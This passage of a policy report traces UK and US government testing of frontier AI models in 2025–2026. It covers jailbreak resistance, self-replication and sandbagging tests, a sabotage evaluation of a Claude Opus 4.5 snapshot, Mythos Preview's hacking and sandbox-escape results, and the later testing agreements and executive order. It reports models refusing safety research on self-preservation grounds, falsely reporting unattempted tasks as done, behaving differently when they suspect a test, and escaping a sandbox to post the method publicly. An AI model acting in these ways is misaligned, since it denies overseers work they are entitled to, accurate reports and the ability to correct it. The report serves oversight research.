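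The institute's staff then tested some model-written protocols in a laboratory and found that they could work. In other internal studies, novices completed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at using photographs to advise on laboratory problems, such as contamination in a dish. The models still failed to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA, from start to finish. Sometimes they found the right sequences but joined them in the wrong order.

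### Safeguards

The institute's attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences during 2025 show how much this work had grown. The Trends Report also compares companies. Answers that testers extracted with universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours of expert effort is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models and only requests related to biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than most other subjects. UK AISI found that the same model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and that some recent models could still be jailbroken with simple methods that anyone could find. A single figure for "AI safeguards" would therefore be misleading.

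More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The testers concluded that resistance depended on how much effort the developer had put into its defences. This is a good reason to test safeguards separately on each release.

In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours of expert labour needed for a jailbreak are a weaker barrier once a program can do some of the work, although an attacker still needs the program and must avoid being banned while it runs.

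### Autonomy and hidden underperformance

The institute's "security" work went beyond protection from criminals and hostile states, and it continued to examine what models might do on their own. In spring 2025 it introduced RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. The model would have to obtain its own weights, get money and computing power, install the copy and keep it running.

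The scores in the Trends Report come from 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. Models did best at the early stages, such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing identity checks for financial services. They did worst at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. The tasks are simplified, and a model that can do each one separately might still be unable to do them all in sequence undetected. In 2025 the testers thought a real attempt at self-replication was unlikely to succeed.

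*Expression of Interest*, a recruitment page from the AI Security Institute, shows that the institute at some point merged its work on hacking and autonomy into a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. The two subjects overlap, since a model trying to escape its developer's control would need to be good at hacking, though a critic could see the merger as autonomy being absorbed into security. In March 2026 the institute published a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed computer environments in which testers run them.

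The institute also examined sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. UK AISI ran a monitor over more than 2,700 records of its own past tests to find out whether models also did it unprompted. It found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently.

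The search could catch only models that wrote down their intentions. The institute also trained a program to recognise signs of sandbagging in the internal activity of small models. The program worked well at every difficulty level, while monitors that read the model's output got worse as the tasks became harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task with tools, possibly because honest mistakes are more common on hard tasks and can look like sandbagging.

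### The alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5

The AI Security Institute's most detailed published test for misbehaviour by a model is its sabotage study of four models, including the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. AI companies already use their models to help with research, and the institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes how a model could sabotage that work to protect itself or its successors from being changed. It might weaken a future model's safety training, hide errors in the programs that monitor that model, or tamper with its training data.

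To build the scenarios, Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model simulates the user and environment for another. They found its simulations unconvincing because the model running the test would invent suspiciously convenient tools or return obviously fake results. So they studied the messages that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to the company's servers, and built a close imitation. They told the model under test that it was a version of Claude Code working inside Anthropic.

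They then combined several elements in each scenario, including the aim of the research and the assistant's task. The research might aim to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, stop it from reporting its users to the authorities without good reason, or change its views on a particular issue. The assistant might have to write training examples, summarise experiments or choose a monitor for another model's output. Some scenarios named the assistant itself as the model being studied, to see whether it would resist being changed. For comparison, the testers also set ordinary research tasks, such as improving a model's mathematics.

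Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user throughout, although it was also one of the models under test. It could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach if the model being tested refused or became suspicious. This gave it several chances to provoke sabotage, but made the results harder to count, because one scenario could branch into several conversations with different endings. The testers therefore used more than one measure of how often models suspected they were being tested, including the average rate across all branches and the rate in the last branch alone.

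Human reviewers confirmed no case of any of the four models sabotaging the research. The automated grader's false alarms mostly involved a model that had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. The testers couldn't entirely rule out that some of this was sabotage, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the task.

Open refusal was a bigger practical problem. The snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research far more often than ordinary research, sometimes arguing that a model's wish to preserve itself was legitimate, or that an AI system should not take part in its own training without human approval. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rarely refused either kind of research. Making another model the subject of the research did not change the overall refusal rate, so self-preservation alone doesn't explain the pattern. The testers had chosen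 the research aims partly because earlier conversations suggested they would provoke unusual behaviour, so refusals in ordinary work are probably much less frequent.

Models did sometimes refuse to help with research. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format descriptions of the study's scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit test records so that models would mistake them for ordinary use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help after reading an explanation of why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot still refused.

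When the models had to work without a user, both often signalled that they had finished a task they hadn't attempted. Souly and colleagues discuss this as a form of refusal, since the models used the signal to end the session. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes did the work. A company that relied on such an assistant would want to check that it had done the tasks it reported as finished.

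### Why a model's suspicion weakens a clean result

A model might recognise a test because the surroundings look artificial or because the task is unusual. To separate the two, the testers took records of their own staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran them again in the simulation. They then asked models which of two records came from a test. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was correct 62% of the time. This suggests the simulated workplace was fairly convincing.

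Models could tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, and often explained that the situations were unusually sensitive and the stakes unusually high. The testers could improve the fake tools further, but that would not remove these cues, because a test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to include safety research.

Recognition matters because a model that would sabotage its work if it believed nobody was watching can pass by behaving well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose such a model recognises nine tests in ten and sabotages the tenth. It will pass a single test 90% of the time, compared with 100% for a model with no inclination to sabotage. The harmless model is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass, so one pass is hardly any evidence that a model is harmless.

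Repeating the test helps if the model randomly fails to recognise some runs as tests. After ten independent tests, the harmless model would be almost three times as likely as the dangerous one to have a clean record. But if every scenario shares a feature that reveals it is a test, the dangerous model can pass all of them, and running thousands more doesn't help. The sabotage scenarios all shared the high stakes that the models pointed out.

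Souly and colleagues reasonably argue that real safety research has high stakes too, so a model that is suspicious in the test might be just as suspicious on the job, and behave just as well. This holds only if the test scenarios resemble the model's real work closely enough, and a patient model could learn to tell the two apart. A model's mention of a test also does not prove that suspicion changed its behaviour. The models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the task were real.

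Without being asked, the snapshot mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it was no worse at recognising tests. When asked directly, it was slightly better at picking out the sabotage scenarios in some settings. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers couldn't read its full reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

The study covered only one kind of harm, and the institute planned to add others. It published two more studies of unwanted behaviour in April 2026, one of them an update to the sabotage tests. That September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models had.

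### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The institute expanded its work on persuasion, one of the subjects it studied that are furthest from what most people would call security. It measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked to a model. Larger models changed more minds. Training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, and small open models trained this way could rival much bigger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, particularly when the testers told them to fill the conversation with facts. *Science* published the research in December 2025.

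The results for elections were less alarming. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. UK AISI estimated that this amounted to 13% of eligible voters. In experiments, looking up political questions with a chatbot improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet did, though the institute acknowledged that other researchers have found otherwise. The institute's original remit included both misinformation and bias, and it kept studying misinformation.

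To study emotional reliance on AI, the institute surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 people in Britain. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. Researchers also watched an online forum for users of Character.AI, which offers AI companions, during outages. In one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number. Many users described anxiety, low mood or trouble sleeping. People who post during an outage are probably the most attached users, so the posts show that severe reliance exists but not how common it is.

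All of this was research on people and on models in general. The institute has published no pre-deployment test of how persuasive a new model was or how strongly users became attached to it.

### Bias and the case against the narrowing

The clearest loss is the work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" in The Independent. He also argued that if the government stopped looking into the data companies use to train their models, it would leave the decisions to the largest internet platforms.

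In a letter to Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) replied for the government that other programmes in his department covered bias. Britain also has regulators for discrimination and data protection, with legal powers that the institute lacks. Birtwistle complained about bias in "AI applications", and a regulator that can examine how an employer or a public body uses a system is better placed to address that than a laboratory testing a general-purpose model.

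This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a regulator usually gets involved after an organisation has started using a product. If a frontier model treats some groups of people unfairly, the fault can spread to thousands of products built on it, and neither Kyle's programmes nor the institute would check for it before release. The critics were right that this left a gap, but the gap existed before February 2025. The institute's list of publications, which goes back to early 2024, contains nothing specifically about bias in models from before or after the renaming.

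The institute expanded its work on self-replication, sabotage and emotional reliance, none of which fits a narrow idea of national security. The prediction that "security" would crowd out everything else therefore looks wrong. The institute's known pre-deployment tests cover a smaller range than its research, but they also began to include alignment after the renaming.

### Google DeepMind and the Alignment Project

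The government announced a new agreement with Google on 11 December 2025, just over three months after lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over Gemini 2.5 Pro. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. The agreement lasts 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding.

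The memorandum does not define "priority" or mention access before release, so it would not prevent another late test like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On access, the government got little beyond what Google DeepMind had promised in June 2023. Most of the document is about public services and science, including a possible "Gemini for Government" product.

A companion memorandum between the company and the institute is more substantial. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company says it extends their work from testing into wider research, with shared access to models, data and ideas, and joint publications. The first of three main subjects is how to monitor a model's written reasoning, which would help with sabotage tests like those on Opus 4.5. The second is "socioaffective misalignment", where a model follows its instructions but still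 harms a person's wellbeing. The third is AI's effect on the economy, which the partners plan to study by simulating real work tasks. An institute confined to national security would have had little reason to research the last two.

The institute also began paying outsiders to work on alignment. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government announcement. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and early backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute (UK government, *The Alignment Project*).

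By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, and its first round included 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Raising money from companies whose models it tests is awkward for the institute, but the grants go to outside researchers, and a company could seek lenient treatment more directly, such as by threatening to withhold its next model.

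The fund doesn't test models, and its projects may take years to produce anything testers can use. But the government set up this international fund five months after the renaming to study the risks that come from models themselves, which is strong evidence that those risks were still a priority for the institute.

### Plans for a binding law

The institute's wide remit is of limited use if a company declines to hand over its model. By autumn 2026 the government had still not passed the law on sharing safety tests that Kyle promised before the 2024 election. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

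That month, ministers proposed adding to the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a clause that would give officials wide freedom to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This would go well beyond the changes on essential services and incident reporting that ministers had been considering. As Smith describes it, the clause would let the government test a system when it chose to, rather than require every developer to submit every frontier model before release. Enforcing it against an American company could be difficult, particularly if the US government objected.

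Institute staff may learn less from a company's engineers if they arrive with legal powers than if the company invites them, and the detailed access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025 would be hard to write into law. On the other hand, without a law, companies that cooperate have no assurance that their competitors will do the same. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grew louder.

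MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted the government to go further. Their report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI, including the lack of legal powers to access models, of a requirement for safety evidence before release, and of a "power to stop". The committee also wanted independent checks on developers' safety claims and controls on how companies use powerful models internally before any public release.

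## April and May 2026: a model with strong hacking skills and five US agreements

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was far better than earlier Claude models at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

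Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before anyone hostile had a comparable tool. No law required Anthropic to restrict access in this way and, according to the model's system card, neither did the company's own safety policy. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

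A company that sells security tools benefits from making them sound powerful, and some people suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests. The UK institute's results were useful because its testers had no product to sell.

### The British test

The main test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimated the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack. It could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt.

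Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and at a rate of 30%, someone who could try five times would do so about 83% of the time.

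Real attackers often can't try five times, because a failed attempt may alert the victim. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. But the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better.

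The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial controls.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on short, expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic also ran 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges that the two institutes had used in 2024, and the model solved every one on all ten attempts. OpenAI's o1 had led the 2024 results with 18 of 40. Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, so a government would learn very little from a new model's score on it.

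In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Some of the newer version's gain could be luck, but the institute warned that later versions of one model can change results as much as a new model does. A single test before release can therefore go out of date without the developer announcing anything.

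In February, the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, but it was hard to tell by how much. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest short-form tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even though the testers had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with older ones.

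The system card almost certainly describes the same British test, though Anthropic does not name the tester. Its description of the two ranges matches, except that it gives the time a human needs for the corporate attack as "over 10 hours". It also reports a result on escaping from a sandbox, a sealed environment in which testers run a model. Mythos Preview could get out by exploiting known weaknesses or mistakes in the set-up, but found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox.

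Anthropic also wrote that outside testers, including government organisations it did not name, had examined the model for loss of control, weapons and harmful manipulation as well as hacking. The UK institute was among those that looked beyond hacking, and tested whether the model would commit sabotage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes "a troubling pattern" in the findings. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

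The UK institute calls its April work pre-deployment testing, but Anthropic's staff had been using early versions of the model since 24 February. The company's most alarming incidents happened with those versions. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Government tests timed to a public launch come too late to catch that kind of problem.

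### Why Washington became interested

Anthropic was on bad terms with the Trump administration that spring. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it.

After the Mythos announcement, other parts of the government wanted to deal with Anthropic despite the Pentagon's label. On 17 April, Boak and O'Brien reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to discuss the model with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO (*White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The National Security Agency was reportedly already using it. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's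 heavy hand* (2026).

The White House was also considering an executive order on vetting new models before release, and officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not have the power to block them. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, went much further in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He suggested that companies should release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the US. The order Trump signed in June left the system voluntary.

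Officials could take Mythos seriously without changing their minds about AI safety in general. A model that finds security holes in every major operating system threatens the government's own computers, and a Chinese company might build one next. The administration had made much the same argument in its 2025 action plan, but now Mythos was a real example. Companies also had a reason to cooperate. People at the leading developers told Axios that they wanted to avoid something more draconian.

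### Two directors in one week

The US institute had no settled leadership when these events began. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher previously at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run it. The Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, 23 April. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the newspaper's anonymous sources, who said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

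The conservative news site The Daily Signal gave a milder account. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected someone else. A department official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts may differ mainly on whether Burns, who was in his first week, counts as having held the job. The Post's explanation is plausible given the quarrel with Anthropic, though his work there was public information, which Hansen found on his LinkedIn profile for *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

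Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Unlike Burns, he had not come from a company that builds frontier models. Burns could have judged from experience what a developer might leave out of a test, but he would also have been testing his former colleagues' work, which would have troubled some people under any administration.

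Fall was director for about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, and the new head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The institute had a permanent director for only a small part of the year when its work grew fastest.

### The agreements of 5 May

Twelve days after news of Fall's selection, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson told Axios were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

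Mythos probably did not cause these agreements, or not by itself. NIST attributes the new terms to the commerce secretary's directives and the action plan, both from the summer of 2025, and negotiating with five companies usually takes longer than four weeks. More likely, the institute had been negotiating for some time and the alarm over Mythos gave everyone a reason to finish.

NIST again published no texts, so the comparison below rests on what it announced in August 2024 and May 2026.

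| Term | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Timing | Access to "major new models" before and after release | Evaluation before release, assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
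| Other agencies | Not mentioned; TRAINS taskforce began in November | Evaluators from across government may take part, and give feedback through TRAINS |
| Stated subject | "AI safety research" | "Frontier AI national security testing" |
| UK institute | To help suggest safety improvements | Not mentioned |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The list of companies is the clearest improvement. It includes Google DeepMind, which had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK institute only after release, and xAI, which had launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Signing an agreement doesn't show that either company went on to submit its best model in good time, but neither can still use the lack of an arrangement as an excuse. The announcement did not include Meta or Amazon, which had both endorsed government testing at Bletchley Park.

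On safeguards, NIST's announcement says that developers "frequently" supply such models, but it doesn't commit them to always doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied such models by 2025, and the word "frequently" suggests that the practice had become routine.

Classified testing matters most for weapons. A government scientist who knows which steps in making a nerve agent are hard can ask a model about those steps, but doing so on an ordinary computer network could expose the secret. Hackers from the intelligence agencies run the same risk with their own methods. Testers can therefore ask better questions in a classified test than those in the public biology question sets the institute used in 2024, but outsiders are unlikely ever to see the answers.

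The term also fits awkwardly with the institute's mandate, because the U.S. Department of Commerce told it in June 2025 to lead "unclassified evaluations". One way to reconcile the two is for the institute to manage the relationship with the company while another agency runs the secret part of the test. NIST mentioned evaluators from across government, which fits that arrangement, but did not explain who would be in charge.

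The stated purpose was narrower than in 2024. NIST lists national-security capabilities and risks, voluntary improvements to products, and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The announcement does not contain the word "safety" or any reference to deception, sabotage or models acting on their own. So the government wanted to test American companies' models partly to find out how far ahead of China's they were.

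The tests may have been broader than the purpose stated in the press release. The agreements also cover "other research", and Microsoft described its American agreement in broader terms than NIST did. Microsoft expected to work with the American institute on ways to probe models for "unexpected behaviors" and failures as well as misuse, and to develop shared datasets and procedures for doing so. That work could include some alignment research. The same day, Microsoft signed a separate agreement with the UK institute, which covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The American announcement contains nothing like the chatbot research.

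The five agreements brought in more of the leading companies and gave testers access that NIST had not advertised in 2024. They also moved the official reason for testing further from safety. The agreements were a clear gain for people worried about cyberattacks, but less reassuring for people worried that a model might deceive its own developer, because a government can have excellent access to a model and never test for that kind of deception.

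### More than 40 evaluations

NIST said the institute had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of advanced models still unreleased. This is the only official count of its testing, and outsiders cannot check it because NIST has published no list of models, dates or subjects.

It is unclear what the number counts. The preceding sentence in the announcement covers tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so "such evaluations" could include all three. If the institute tests one model for hacking, biology and chemistry, that might count as one evaluation or three. Tests of several versions of the same model could also raise the total, as could the published tests of Chinese models, which needed no agreement.

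Published documents identify only six products that the US government tested before release: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI had acknowledged American tests of models it did not name, so the gap between six and 40 does not suggest that NIST inflated its figure. NIST's count is good evidence that testing continued after "safety" was removed from the institute's name, but it is little help in judging how thorough the tests were or whether they covered each company's strongest models.

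NIST also did not reveal whether Mythos Preview was among the unreleased models. Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking skills with American officials, and the Post described assessing models like Mythos as part of the institute's job. The UK institute published a success rate and a description of its range within weeks, but the US institute published no comparable result for Mythos.

### The announcement disappears

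The page was gone within a week of the announcement. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the link led to an error message on 11 May and later to the institute's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered questions about the removal.

The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the institute's staff were ordered to take the page down and were not told why. It connects the deletion to a fight over who should test frontier models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence officials, and that other countries would stop seeing the tests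 as neutral. A third group, close to the industry, thought any new rules would slow American companies down.

This explanation fits the timing, but no official has confirmed it. Commerce still had a good argument, since the companies took part by choice and many of their customers are abroad. But the intelligence agencies know more about foreign hackers than a standards agency does, and the agreements already let other agencies join the tests. There was no sign that the deletion cancelled the agreements, but it removed the main public description of them, leaving readers to rely on archived copies and news reports.

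### The consortium loses "safety" too

On 29 May, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. It had set up the group of more than 280 organisations in 2023 to work on guidelines and measurement. NIST presented the change as an expansion, with more attention to innovation, adoption and promoting American AI. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) called it a "refocused direction", which seems more accurate.

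The consortium does not test companies' models before release, so the change had no direct effect on the five agreements. The change matters because the consortium's members help develop the methods that testers use. Much of the earlier work was to continue, and one of the six new task groups restarted an old one on chemical and biological security. Others would draft standards for testing AI systems, look for gaps in evaluation methods and design templates for documenting models. One group, run with an intelligence research agency, would study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, but its aim was to make language models dependable for intelligence analysts. None of the six groups has alignment as its stated subject.

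Members also had to accept tight limits on what they could say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, gives them a fixed paragraph for describing their involvement and tells them to make no other public statements about the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements, but must send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance before publishing it.

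## June to September 2026: the executive order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the US institute announced its five agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order created a second way for the federal government to see new models early. Security agencies run this process, which is limited to hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long, and less than a page covers testing.

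Most of the rest of the order concerns defending computer networks. Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their systems. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where officials and companies could coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. This coordination was needed because the partners using Claude Mythos Preview were finding so many flaws. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get help with security tools, including access to the most powerful models "where appropriate".

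### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to produce a secret test and a voluntary procedure for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking ability. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further. Officials may still share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

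The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials. Read strictly, this phrase refers only to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the director as also responsible for applying it to particular models. That is probably right, since the order names nobody else to do so.

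Under the voluntary procedure, which officials call the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose those partners, which would get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders.

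Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can therefore decline at any stage, and the agencies cannot use this section to hold up a release. The order also does not specify what the agencies should do if they find something alarming.

### Thirty days before what?

The order's access period of up to 30 days ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Many news reports got this slightly wrong. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes access to models "for up to 30 days before they're released", and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the 30 days run to the models' "wider release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing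 for members of Congress, describes the timing correctly.

The order counts its 30 days back from partner access rather than public release, and the timing of Mythos Preview shows why that matters. Anthropic gave the model to partners on 7 April and, according to Gizmodo, released a public version with extra safeguards in the second week of June. Under the order's wording, the government's window could have opened on 8 March and closed before the first partner got access. If the 30 days had run to public release, the window would have opened around 10 May, when dozens of organisations had already been using the model for a month.

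The actual wording is therefore better for testers than the common version, but weaker in one way, because it sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and the public's. A developer could give a model to a power company on Monday and to everybody else on Tuesday, leaving the power company little time for repairs. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would be within the terms.

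### The draft that Trump didn't sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. CyberScoop reported that this draft gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, and that Trump postponed the signing hours before the White House was due to announce it.

His official reason was that the order might have become a "blocker" to innovation. *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem*, a news article from June, adds that the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies at the last minute, and several could not come, though they signalled support. It also mentions reports of a fight inside the administration between cybersecurity experts and officials committed to deregulation.

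Trump's stated reason explains the cut from 90 days to 30 better than the absences do, since those would explain only a delay of a week or two. At the rate the UK institute had estimated in February, the length of hacking task a model can complete grows by about 55% in 90 days and 16% in 30, so a developer that waited 90 days could easily end up selling an outdated model.

The subject of the tests may also have narrowed. CyberScoop described the draft tests as covering "cybersecurity and national security concerns", while the signed order covers only hacking. But CyberScoop's description is one line about a draft, and the drafters may never have planned tests for anything besides hacking.

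### One model, step by step

Suppose an American company is close to finishing a model called Heron, which is very good at writing attack software, and hopes to put it on sale on 1 December.

On 1 October the company asks the government whether Heron is covered. It can't easily work this out itself, because the test and the threshold are secret. The agencies run the benchmark. Suppose the threshold is 60 (the real one may not be a single number) and Heron scores 70. The NSA director then designates Heron a covered frontier model.

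On 10 October, once the lawyers have settled who may handle the model and where, the company gives the agencies access until 9 November at the latest. Meanwhile, the company and the officials agree on a list of partners, perhaps a grid operator, a large bank and the maker of a web browser. Those partners get Heron on 9 November and have about three weeks to look for security flaws in their own systems before the model goes on sale.

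The company could opt out at several points. It could choose not to ask in October whether Heron was covered, or it could learn that Heron was covered and decline to give access. If the agencies discovered on 5 November that Heron could shut down a power station, they could ask the company to wait, but Section 3 gives them no way to require it.

If Heron had scored 55, the procedure would have ended there, even if Heron were the best model in the world at explaining how to make a dangerous virus. The company might still have sent it to the US institute for a biological test under a separate agreement. The executive order neither requires nor prevents this.

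A developer that plans to publish its model's weights could follow the same steps up to the last one. Once the weights were published, neither the developer nor the government could take the model back, so a mistake in the first 30 days would have much more serious consequences.

### The institute's place in the order

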